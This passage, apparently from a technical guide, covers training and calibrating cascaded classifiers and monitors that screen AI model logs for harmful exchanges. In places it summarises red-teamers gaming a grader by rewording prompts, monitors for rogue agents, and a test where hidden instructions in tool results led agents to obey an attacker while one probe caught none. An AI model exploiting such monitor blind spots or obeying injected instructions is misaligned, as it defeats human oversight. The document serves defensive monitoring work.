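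Red-team transcripts, which record people trying to break a system, contain ingenuity that experts' direct questions lack. But red-teamers work toward whatever earns the reward. In Anthropic's 2025 program, they had to get answers to ten fixed questions, so the transcripts repeat the same few subjects. Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the grading instead of the classifiers, by producing very long answers or by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent. One participant turned a question about extracting ricin, a toxin, into one about extracting protein. Labeling such an exchange "harmful" could teach a classifier to flag ordinary biochemistry.

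Successful attacks also reflect the weaknesses of the system they target, and the same person's attempts resemble one another. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tested its newer classifiers only on transcripts from people whose exchanges it had not used in training, so that this resemblance would not inflate the results.

A language model can also do the red-teaming, with mixed results. Automated attacks improved the classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 program. Anthropic left automated red-teaming data out of the training set for its later chemical weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the prohibited categories, which made the labels unreliable. Sharma and colleagues advise checking that a helpful-only model gives a harmful answer to each generated attack.

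With soft labels, a larger classifier gives each exchange a probability of being harmful, such as 0.6 for a borderline case and 0.99 for a blatant one, and the smaller classifier learns to reproduce these values. This can convey which cases are borderline, but it adds no new harmful exchanges, and the smaller classifier also learns the larger one's mistakes. If the developer then uses the larger classifier as the second stage, the two stages will tend to make the same errors. Anthropic's probe did about as well with plain harmful-or-benign labels, so soft labels are probably not worth that risk unless they bring a clear improvement.

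### Hard negatives and the bootstrapping loop

A hard negative is a benign exchange that closely resembles a harmful one. These are rare in random traffic. The example cascade raises about 500 false alarms a day on 10 million exchanges, or one in 20,000, so a random sample of 10,000 benign exchanges has only about a 40% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

Bootstrapping finds these exchanges by using the cascade's own errors:

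1. Run the current cascade on benign traffic.
2. Collect the exchanges it wrongly flags.
3. Label them benign, add them to the training data and retrain.
4. Reset the thresholds and repeat with fresh traffic.

Viola and Jones trained their face detector this way, finding non-faces for each new stage by running the existing stages over pictures that contained no faces. Live traffic isn't guaranteed to be free of harmful exchanges. Of the roughly 500,000 exchanges that the example's first stage escalates, only 98 are harmful, so a developer could label them all benign and be wrong about 0.02% of the time. But 90 of the 590 final flags, or 15%, are harmful, and labeling them benign in the training data would train the classifier to miss the cases it had caught. Someone has to review the final flags first, which takes about 49 hours for each day of traffic.

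Sharma and colleagues tried correcting the classifier's errors by subject instead of by individual exchange. They identified the subjects that one version refused too often, added them to the permitted list and trained the next version on new synthetic examples. This reduced false alarms in preliminary experiments. The developer also need not keep users' text for training, and can generate hundreds of varied examples from one false alarm about, say, pool chlorine. However, the generated examples may lack whatever detail caused the original error.

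Developers can also build hard negatives by matching each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply. Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies are built this way, so a probe that reacts only to the topic does no better than chance on them. Training on such pairs would make a classifier depend more on the reply itself.

Each round of bootstrapping should measure recall on harmful examples kept out of training, because as the benign examples become more similar to the harmful ones, the classifier may stop flagging either. Once reviewers disagree about most of the new false alarms, further rounds will mainly add noise.

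### Training the second stage on what the first escalates

In the running example, the first stage passes only 5% of benign traffic to the second. If the second stage's benign training examples were a random sample of all traffic, 95% of them would be of a kind that the first stage filters out. Drawing them from escalated exchanges avoids this waste, and the first stage provides 500,000 of those a day.

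Search engines have the same structure, with a fast first stage that retrieves candidate documents and a slower second stage that ranks them. *HYRR* (2022) notes that many systems use the first stage to generate training examples for the second. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system for finding the scientific paper behind a claim, explains that they do this because the second stage only receives candidates that the first one returns.

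In *Rethink Training of BERT Rerankers in Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline*, Gao, Dai and Callan (2021) measured the effect of changing the first stage by testing four versions of it on a collection of 3 million documents. The table below compares two of them, a standard keyword search with its default settings and HDCT, a stronger method that uses a language model to estimate how much each word matters. The score is 100 if the right document always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

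| Second stage trained on candidates from | Score with keyword search | Score with HDCT |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 36.97 | 28.98 |
| HDCT | 35.80 | 40.84 |

With the second stage trained on keyword-search candidates, switching the first stage from keyword search to the stronger HDCT lowered the system's score from 36.97 to 28.98. Retraining the second stage on HDCT's candidates raised the score to 40.84. Gao and colleagues explain that a stronger first stage makes more convincing mistakes, which share superficial features with the right answers. A second stage trained on less convincing mistakes can rely on those features and then fails when they no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second stage trained on HDCT's candidates lost only about one point when used with keyword search.

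A log screen could have the same problem when a developer changes its first stage, for example from a small text classifier to a probe. Suppose each escalates 5% of traffic, but the classifier would have escalated only half of the exchanges the probe does. The second stage would then receive about 250,000 exchanges a day unlike those it was trained on. If it wrongly flagged 1% of these and still wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, false alarms would rise from 500 a day to about 2,750, even if the new first stage were better on its own. The developer should run both first stages in parallel for a while, collect what the new one escalates and retrain the second stage on it before switching.

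Gao and colleagues also prevented the drop by changing the loss. Their loss compares the right document with several wrong ones retrieved for the same query, so features that all the candidates share don't help tell them apart. Under this loss, the second stage trained on keyword candidates scored 40.78 with HDCT, and retraining raised the score to 43.38. Log screens don't have queries, but grouping each harmful exchange with benign ones on the same subject might have a similar effect.

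Anthropic used its standard training procedure for both stages of its text-based cascade, so a cascade can work well without specialized training for the second stage. A general-purpose second stage may also adapt more easily to a new first stage. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that training data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers. A sensible compromise is to train the second stage mostly on escalated exchanges but include some random traffic to partly prepare it for changes in the first stage.

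### How Google DeepMind divided its data

Developers need separate data to train a classifier, to choose among versions and set the threshold (validation), and to measure the result (testing). Kramár and colleagues deliberately used a different kind of data for each.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | from one Google service | from another service, no coding | from that other service, coding only |
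| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Very long ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Very long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one of the three columns. But excluding exact copies is not enough if the training and test prompts come from the same source, because a probe might learn the habits of one service's users. Using coding prompts only in the test set also makes the test harder, since they are more easily confused with attacks.

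The very long prompts are missing from training because they contain up to about a million tokens, and their activations don't fit in the processors' memory. Training on them also cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They could only confirm this by testing the probes on long prompts.

They built those prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. This produced 2,147 candidate attacks, but the researchers removed 1,711 whose requests also appeared in the training data, leaving 436. Without this check, the probe could have appeared to work on long prompts only because it had been trained on the same requests. The test is still somewhat artificial, because a real attacker's long prompt would probably contain related material throughout, not one harmful request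 among unrelated code.

The validation set used to choose the threshold contains only ordinary non-coding prompts and short attacks. The threshold rule gives the false-alarm rate on the ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on the attacks. At the running example's prevalence, benign exchanges are so much more common than harmful ones that the rule still gives one miss the same weight as about 10,000 false alarms.

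The validation set contains no hard negatives, so they don't affect the threshold. This keeps the test independent, but the threshold may work poorly on harder traffic. Kramár and colleagues also found that the training run that did best on their validation data often wasn't the one that did best on the test, and they suggest that a better mix of validation data might help. A developer preparing to deploy a system, rather than comparing probe designs, should set the threshold on data as close as possible to live traffic.

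### Correcting a score for prevalence

Harmful examples make up a far larger share of training data than of real traffic. Kramár and colleagues list 1,969 attacks and 1,206 ordinary prompts in their training data, not counting the hard negatives. A classifier trained on such a mixture greatly overestimates the probability of harm in live traffic.

The correction is easiest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A well-calibrated classifier's odds are the strength of the evidence in the text multiplied by the odds of harm in its training data. If the classifier sees live traffic instead, it overstates the odds by the ratio of the training odds to the real odds. Therefore

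corrected odds = classifier's odds × (real odds / training odds).

For a logit, the same correction is a subtraction:

corrected logit = logit − ln(training odds / real odds).

Suppose the training data is half harmful and half benign, for odds of 1 to 1, while the real odds in the example stream are 1 to 99,999. A score of 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 in the training data. The corrected odds are 99 to 99,999, so the real probability of harm is only about 0.1%. The real probability reaches 50% only at a score of 99.999%, or a logit of about 11.5.

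Each stage's scores need their own correction. About one in 5,100 of the exchanges that reach the second stage is harmful. If the second stage were also trained on balanced data, an exchange it scored at 99% would have only about a 1.9% chance of being harmful.

The correction subtracts the same number from every logit, so it doesn't change which exchanges score highest. A developer who chooses a threshold from measured error rates doesn't need it, but it matters when someone reads a score as a probability, for example to decide whether a flag is worth five minutes of a reviewer's time.

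The correction also assumes that the harmful and benign training examples each resemble their real counterparts, but bootstrapping breaks this assumption by adding extra hard negatives. If hard negatives make up half of the benign training data but only 5% of benign traffic, they are overrepresented tenfold, and the corrected odds of harm for similar exchanges will be about ten times too low. Weighting the training examples by their real frequencies would fix this, but would also undo much of the benefit of adding hard negatives. Developers usually get better results by using the score only to rank exchanges and setting the threshold on a separate calibration set of real traffic.

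### When the labels are wrong

Label errors limit how accurately a developer can measure a classifier. Suppose a developer tests one on 100,000 examples labeled benign, of which 100 (0.1%) are actually harmful. The classifier flags 50 examples, for a measured false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The developer can't tell from this rate whether all 50 are false alarms or all 50 are mislabeled harmful exchanges, which would make the true false-alarm rate zero.

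A perfect classifier would flag all 100 mislabeled examples, so its measured false-alarm rate would be 0.1%, twice the other classifier's. A developer who picked the classifier with the lower rate would choose the one that misses at least half of the harm.

In general, if a share ε of the benign examples is really harmful, and the classifier has false-alarm rate f and recall r on those examples,

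measured false-alarm rate = (1 − ε)f + εr.

The second term is negligible only when εr is much smaller than f. The developer can remove it without rechecking all 100,000 labels, because only flagged examples count as false alarms. Reviewing the 50 flagged examples would take about four hours and would be enough, as long as the reviewers can recognize harm.

Unselected traffic has far fewer of these errors, since only 0.001% of the example stream is harmful. If a single classifier's measured false-alarm rate on that traffic is 0.05%, mislabeling can account for very little of it. But the full cascade's true false-alarm rate is only 0.005%, so counting all 590 of its daily flags as false alarms would overstate that rate by 18%.

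Mislabeled attacks similarly distort recall. If 5% of the "harmful" test examples are harmless, even a perfect classifier will appear to miss 5%. Kramár and colleagues suspect that label errors explain some of the poor results in their tests. Rewriting an attack often causes these errors, because the new version may no longer ask for anything dangerous. Kramár and colleagues counted an attack they had rewritten as a story as successful only if the model's reply was at least as harmful as an unguarded model's reply to the original request. Sharma and colleagues discarded altered prompts whose answers overlapped too little with the answers to the originals.

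Checkervarty kept examples of harmful replies only if two language models agreed with the intended label, and checked 30% to 40% by hand. Requiring agreement removes many careless errors, but it can also remove the ambiguous cases that a log screen finds hardest, which makes the test easier than real traffic. If both models misapply the policy in the same way, the wrong label survives the filter, and a classifier that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

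## Setting thresholds that bound false alarms

After training a cascade, the developer has to decide how high a score must be before the system flags an exchange. Usually, the developer runs the cascade on a calibration set, made up of exchanges not used in training, and picks a threshold that few benign exchanges exceed. Statistical methods can provide a guarantee for this threshold, such as a 95% chance that the true false-alarm rate is at most 0.01%. But even when one measure of false alarms is guaranteed to be low, another can be very high.

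### What a bound can limit

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign exchanges that the system wrongly flags. Reviewers care more about how many false alarms they receive each day, users care more about their chance of being wrongly flagged, and people who act on flags care more about the share of flags that are false. The table shows what each limit on the false-alarm rate would allow in the example stream if recall stayed at 90%. The column for users assumes that a person has 20 benign exchanges a day for a year and that errors are independent.

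| Limit on the false-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Chance of wrongly flagging the user within a year | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | over 99% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 52% | 92% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 31% | 85% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 7% | 53% |

A limit of 0.01% sounds strict, but it allows a system in which more than nine flags in ten are false.

When harm is more common, a smaller share of flags are false under the same limit on the false-alarm rate. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for agents that go rogue, using a set of cases of which 8.1% were rogue. One monitor, a language-model judge, had a 5.6% false-alarm rate, and about 60% of the cases it flagged were rogue.

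Repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate for an agent's whole task, just as they do for a session. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the example of a 5% rate per check, which becomes 40% over ten independent checks. A developer who promises to interrupt at most 5% of harmless tasks therefore has to calibrate the threshold on whole tasks, using the highest score in each.

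Most methods limit the false-alarm rate per benign exchange, because this rate depends only on the classifier and the benign traffic. The developer can then choose the limit based on how many false alarms reviewers can handle. If they can handle 200 a day, the limit for the example stream should be 0.002%.

### Why a measured rate is not a bound

Suppose a developer scores 10,000 benign exchanges and sets the threshold so that exactly ten of them, or 0.1%, score above it. The threshold depends on the few highest scores in the sample, so another sample would give a different threshold. There is about a 58% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.17%.

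Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this mistake 1,000 times. Each time, they drew 1,000 examples from two equally common classes and chose the lowest threshold whose measured false-alarm rate was at most 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% in about half the runs. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the measured rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

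*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) makes the same criticism of a security system whose threshold was the best-performing setting on the calibration data. Such a threshold can fit the quirks of a small or unlucky sample, and no theorem bounds its error.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues solve this by aiming for a false-alarm rate below the limit, with a margin that depends on the sample size. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. It follows the Neyman-Pearson approach from hypothesis testing, which caps one kind of error and minimizes the other. The developer chooses a limit α for the false-alarm rate and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, then does the following.

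1. Score n benign exchanges that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, T_(1) to T_(n).
3. For each rank k, calculate

   v(k) = Σ_(j=k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j),

   where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and flag every exchange that scores above T_(k).

To see where the formula comes from, let s be the ideal threshold, the score that a share α of all benign exchanges exceeds. The false-alarm rate exceeds α only if T_(k) falls below s, which requires at least k of the n calibration scores to be below s. Each score falls below s with probability 1 − α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the probability that this number is k or more. This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier gets the same guarantee but has worse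 recall.

The strictest threshold the method can choose is the highest calibration score, T_(n). It fails only if all n scores are below s, which has probability (1 − α)^n. This must be no greater than δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ at 5%, the developer needs at least 2,995 benign exchanges for a limit α of 0.1%, 5,990 for 0.05% and 29,956 for 0.01%, or about 3/α. With fewer exchanges, the method can't produce any threshold.

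The minimum is enough for the guarantee but usually gives a threshold that is much too strict. The next table shows this for a limit of 0.1%, again with δ at 5%.

| Benign calibration exchanges | Number that may score above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% |

At the minimum, the system raises only a third of the false alarms it is allowed and misses harmful exchanges that a lower threshold would catch. The guarantee is the same in every row, so the benefit of the extra data is higher recall.

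### Calibrating a cascade

In a cascade, the developer should calibrate the final verdict rather than each stage separately. Once the first-stage threshold is fixed, each calibration exchange gets a final score, which is the second stage's score if the first stage escalates the exchange and minus infinity if it doesn't. The umbrella algorithm sets the second threshold from these final scores. The guarantee covers the whole cascade however often the two stages make the same errors, because the method doesn't multiply their separate error rates.

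The second stage needs to score only the calibration exchanges that the first stage escalates. For a limit of 0.01%, that is about 1,500 of the 29,956. The others still count toward n.

A developer could instead draw the calibration set from escalated traffic, but would then have to change the limit. If the first stage escalates 5% of benign exchanges, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.01% allows the second stage to wrongly flag 0.2% of the benign exchanges it receives. The calibration set then needs at least 1,497 escalated exchanges, so the second stage processes about the same number of exchanges either way.

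Some reviewers, like the prompted Gemini models, return only a verdict. With no second threshold to adjust, the developer can adjust the first. The final score is then the first stage's score if the reviewer would flag the exchange, and minus infinity otherwise. The algorithm finds how high the first stage's score must be for the reviewer's flag to count.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a simpler procedure for Anthropic's text-based cascade. Anthropic set the second stage's threshold so that this stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if run alone, and set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of examples from its own red-teaming. If the second stage makes the final decision, the cascade can flag only what that stage would flag alone, so it flags at most 0.1% of the same conversations. This limit is loose, since the cascade flagged only 0.036%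 of production traffic. The 0.1% is also a measured rate, with no margin for sampling error. The limit does not apply to Anthropic's later production system, which averages the two stages' scores and can therefore flag an exchange that the second stage alone would clear.

### Choosing two thresholds together

Fixing the first threshold in advance can reduce recall, because a stricter first stage with a more lenient second stage might catch more harmful outputs for the same number of false alarms. But a developer who tries 100 pairs of thresholds on one calibration set and keeps the best pair that seems to meet the false-alarm limit may well choose one that met it only by chance.

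Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. The developer lists the pairs before looking at the calibration data and presumes that every pair breaks the limit until the data show otherwise. For each pair, the developer counts the false alarms among the n benign exchanges and calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing so few if the true rate were exactly α:

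p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ observed false alarms).

A single pair passes if p is at most δ. With many pairs, the test has to be stricter. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of pairs. For example, with 10,000 benign exchanges, a false-alarm limit of 0.1% and δ at 5%, a single pair passes with up to four false alarms. If there are 100 pairs, each can have at most one.

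Except with probability δ, every pair that passes meets the limit. The developer can therefore choose any of them, such as the one that catches the most harmful test examples. If no pair passes, the method returns nothing.

Bonferroni's correction is more conservative than necessary because neighboring pairs flag nearly the same exchanges. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer orders the pairs, usually from strictest to most lenient, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The order must not depend on the calibration data. With one threshold the order is obvious, but with two the developer has to choose a path through the grid, and on a bad path testing may stop before it reaches the best pair.

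Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once. A developer might want at most 0.01% false alarms and, to stay within a computing budget, at most 5% escalations. The method computes a p-value for each limit at each pair of thresholds, and uses the larger p-value to determine whether the pair passes.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on images. They used one threshold to reject images unlike the classifier's usual kind and another to choose which labels to list for the rest. They allowed the system to reject 5% of ordinary images and to omit the right label for 1% of those it accepted, with a 10% chance of breaking either limit. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, one version of the method broke a limit 10% of the time, the rate they had allowed, and still recognized more than 99% of the unusual images.

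Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of the two error rates, with false alarms weighted ten times as heavily as misses. This rule does not limit either rate. If one threshold gives 1% false alarms and 10% misses, and another gives 0.1% and 25%, the weighted sums are 20% and 26%. The rule therefore selects the first, which would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day on the example stream instead of 10,000. A weighted sum is a sensible way to rank probe designs because it reduces each one to a single number, but a developer with a fixed number of reviewers needs a limit on false alarms.

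### Limiting the share of false flags

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to limit the share of flags that are false. The method again starts with n benign calibration exchanges. Each new exchange gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration exchanges that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the new exchange is benign, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, so the chance that p is 5% or less is at most 5%.

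In a stream of millions, many benign exchanges will have tiny p-values by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows for this by comparing the p-values with a rising series of limits. The developer sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p_(i) ≤ i × q / m.

The system flags the i exchanges with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of its flags will be false.

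For example, suppose five exchanges have p-values of 0.001, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, and q is 10%. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the system flags the first three. The exchange with a p-value of 0.05 would not have been flagged if it had been the only suspicious one. The procedure therefore flags more on days with more harm, while a fixed threshold flags the same share of benign exchanges every day. Because the procedure requires the whole batch, it suits log review but not real-time blocking.

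The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when harm is rare. Suppose a developer hopes to flag 90 harmful exchanges a day and will accept 90 false alarms. With q at 50%, the 180th p-value must be no more than 180 × 0.5 / 10,000,000, or 9 in a million. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs about 111,000 benign calibration exchanges. If only one flag in ten may be false, the developer needs about a million. Applying the procedure only to the 500,000 exchanges that the first stage escalates, and calibrating on escalated benign exchanges, reduces these numbers to about 5,600 and 50,000.

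Even with enough data, the procedure can't separate harmful exchanges from benign ones any better than the classifier does. At 90% recall, 85% of the example cascade's flags are false. Limiting that share to 50% would make the cascade flag only its highest-scoring exchanges, and on some days none.

The limit also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that this average is of limited use to a company with only one set. With 1,600 calibration examples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate could quite possibly be above 1.5%. Their correction raises the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets, they are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ at 10%, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to about 0.0046, and the developer would need more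 than four times as many benign exchanges to reach p-values as small as before.

### Calibrating on unlabelled traffic

These methods call for benign exchanges, and at five minutes each, labeling 29,956 of them would take about 2,500 hours. When harm is rare, the developer can skip the labels and calibrate on a random sample of live traffic. This limits the flag rate instead of the false-alarm rate. Since

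flag rate = πr + (1 − π)f,

the false-alarm rate f can't exceed the flag rate divided by 1 − π. At the example's prevalence, limiting the flag rate to 0.01% limits the false-alarm rate to 0.0100001%.

The method lowers recall because the few harmful exchanges in the sample tend to have the highest scores. It treats them as false alarms, so it sets the threshold higher than necessary. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same effect in other kinds of data, where outliers in the calibration set often pushed the false-alarm rate far below its target. It also warns that the guarantee can fail if the outliers score lower than normal examples. In the example stream, harmful exchanges are so rare that such a failure could raise the false-alarm rate by only about one part in 100,000.

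How much recall the developer loses depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the final scores of benign and harmful exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for 90% recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. With a very large calibration set, recall would be as follows.

| Limit | Recall, calibrated on benign exchanges | Recall, calibrated on unlabelled traffic |
|---|---|---|
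| 0.01% | 93% | 92% |
| 0.005% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.001% | 82% | 73% |

The loss is small until the limit approaches the prevalence. In the last row the two are equal, so the harmful exchanges account for most of the flags the limit allows. The developer can recover nearly all the loss by having someone read the highest-scoring exchanges in the sample and remove the harmful ones. Reading the top 50 would take about four hours.

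A cascade in operation already scores all its traffic, so an unlabelled calibration set of a million exchanges takes almost no extra work to collect. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% from its shadow deployment is a flag rate measured on unlabelled traffic. With a million exchanges, chance errors in the threshold become negligible, and the main risk is that future traffic will differ from the sample.

### CRC Monitor

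*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* applies similar methods to text as it is generated. A separate model, the verifier, scores how safe the text is at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, calls the system CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control, the method that sets the threshold. A safe sequence counts as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step, so the limit on false alarms already accounts for repeated checks.

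Conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe calibration sequences and ε is the limit. The added 1 treats the next safe sequence as if it were certain to be a false alarm. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 999 safe sequences, a third of what the umbrella algorithm needs with δ at 5%. The saving comes from a weaker promise, since the limit holds only on average over calibration sets. The paper also tests a stricter version, UCB, which requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to be below ε, and so keeps the true rate below ε with probability 1 − δ.

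The paper compares both versions of the simple threshold with e-valuator, which trains a separate estimator for each step and uses the whole history of scores. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B attempted mathematics problems, and the monitors had to catch the wrong solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both versions of the simple threshold kept false alarms within their limits, but one version of e-valuator exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%. The e-valuator monitors caught somewhat more wrong solutions, but they raised the alarm later than the simple thresholds, which did so about halfway through.

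On harmful text, the simple thresholds caught nearly all the harmful replies with the token-by-token verifier. With Llama Guard, one version of e-valuator caught more, perhaps because a series of weak scores can contain evidence that no single score does. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, when false alarms were limited to 20%, that version caught roughly 54% of harmful replies, compared with roughly 32% for the simple thresholds.

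The paper also tried replacing the verifier with the lowest probability that Mistral gave to any token it wrote in a step, which takes almost no extra compute to obtain. False alarms still stayed within the limit, but the monitors caught fewer wrong solutions. At a limit of about 30%, they caught around half, compared with more than 90% when they used the verifier.

The developer can also set the threshold to limit misses, by calibrating on unsafe sequences and accepting the resulting false-alarm rate. In the mathematics test, a low limit on misses led to many false alarms. This version would suit the first stage of log screening, where high recall matters most, but it needs harmful examples that resemble real ones.

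The paper is good evidence that a single calibrated threshold can keep the false-alarm rate within a set limit on real model outputs. It provides little evidence about the lower limits that log screening needs. The comparison of signals used limits from 5% to 50%, and even 5% would mean 500,000 false alarms a day on the example stream.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration set resembles the traffic the system will screen, so they can fail under distribution shift. Their other requirements differ.

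| Method | What it limits | How firmly | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm | false-alarm rate | with probability 1 − δ | benign exchanges, in calibration and in use, are independent draws from the same distribution |
| Learn then Test | any error rate measurable on the calibration set | with probability 1 − δ, for all passing settings at once | independent draws from the same distribution, and a list of settings made in advance |
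| Conformal p-values with Benjamini-Hochberg | share of flags that are false | on average | a clean calibration set, and benign exchanges that are independent draws from the same distribution |
| Conformal risk control | false-alarm rate | on average | calibration and live examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely |
| Weighted error | nothing | – | – |

The formula assumes that exchanges are independent, which is less accurate when many come from the same user. Suppose a developer collects 30,000 benign exchanges from 300 pilot users, 100 from each, and sets the threshold at the highest score. By the formula, this should keep the false-alarm rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. But suppose one user in 1,000 is a toxicologist whose every exchange scores higher than anything the other users write. If the pilot includes no toxicologists, the system will wrongly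 flag everything they write after deployment. That makes the false-alarm rate 0.1%, ten times the limit, assuming toxicologists write as much as everyone else. The chance of exceeding the limit is therefore 74% instead of 5%, because the 30,000 exchanges provide only 300 independent observations of what users are like.

Drawing the sample at random from a full day's traffic mostly avoids this. If a million users have ten exchanges each, fewer than 3% of the exchanges in a random sample of 30,000 will come from the same user as another exchange in the sample. But using all 10 million exchanges would not give 10 million independent examples, because they come from only a million people.

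A developer can also calibrate on users, taking each benign user's highest score in a month. Then n is the number of users, and the guarantee limits the share of benign users whom the system flags at least once in a month. This is closer to what users care about, but it requires a higher threshold, so the system will miss more harm.

Gao applied this kind of calibration to agents, using the umbrella algorithm's rule with δ at 5%. In one test, an attacker hid instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, and monitors predicted whether the agent would obey. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and the highest score among the safe attempts counted as one calibration example. With 100 such examples and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the two main probe-based monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases that had safe attempts. If the calibration and test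 cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring, so a difference between them was almost certainly the cause.

In another test, Gao had only 23 independent benign examples for calibration, although the recordings of browser tasks produced 2,237 separate checks in the test set alone. The method needs at least 29 such examples to limit the false-alarm rate to 10%, and 59 to limit it to 5%, so it set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Counting that as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

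A threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit may also miss every harmful output. One probe in the hidden-instruction test had a high AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, it raised no false alarms and detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

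## Estimating what the screen misses

Reviewers find out which flags are false, so a developer learns a cascade's precision from routine review. Misses are harder to count because they are in traffic that nobody reads. The example cascade would produce the same 90 correct flags a day whether it missed 10 harmful exchanges (90% recall) or 1,000 (8% recall).

In *Beyond the Prompt*, the data company Snowflake reports testing a detector for cyber misuse on its own agent sessions. It reviewed 610 of the flagged sessions, confirmed 21 detections, cleared 561 sessions as authorized engineering or security work, and left 28 unresolved. Precision was therefore between 3% and 8%, depending on how many of the unresolved sessions were misuse. Reviewing flagged sessions can't establish the detector's recall, because it doesn't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed. To estimate recall, a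 developer has to search some of the unflagged traffic, or plant harmful exchanges in the stream and count how many the screen catches.

### Auditing the discarded traffic

An audit sample is a random selection of discarded exchanges that a reviewer checks for misses. For example, OpenAI forwards a random 5% of unflagged activity to its next layer.

In the example stream, the first stage discards about 9.5 million exchanges a day, 2 of which are harmful. A 5% sample of these contains 475,000 exchanges a day and includes a harmful one about once every ten days.

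How reassuring is that? If a share q of the discarded exchanges is harmful, the chance that n random ones include no harmful exchange is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3. A developer who finds nothing can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that

q ≤ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For one day's audit, the limit is 3/475,000, or about 6 in a million. That allows up to about 60 misses among the day's 9.5 million discarded exchanges. If the first stage escalated 98 harmful exchanges and missed 60, its recall would be only 62%. The next table shows what longer runs without a find would establish.

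| Days without a find | Exchanges audited | Misses a day still possible | Lowest first-stage recall still possible | Chance of such a run with 2 misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475,000 | 60 | 62% | 90% |
| 10 | 4.75 million | 6 | 94% | 37% |
| 30 | 14.25 million | 2 | 98% | 5% |

Thirty clean days would be good evidence, but a first stage with 98% recall would rarely produce them. The developer would more likely find a few misses and have to estimate the miss rate from them. After 100 days the audit should have found about ten, which would suggest that the first stage misses between 1 and 3.7 harmful outputs a day and has a recall between 96% and 99%. This estimate is useful but takes more than three months to get and describes the average over that time.

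The audit also nearly doubles the second stage's workload, from 500,000 exchanges a day to 975,000, and raises the compute per exchange from 6 units to almost 11. If the second stage wrongly flagged 0.1% of the audited exchanges, reviewers would have another 475 flags to read each day, which would take about 40 hours, and would find one harmful exchange every ten days. The false-alarm rate may well be lower on discarded traffic, which is mostly easy to classify.

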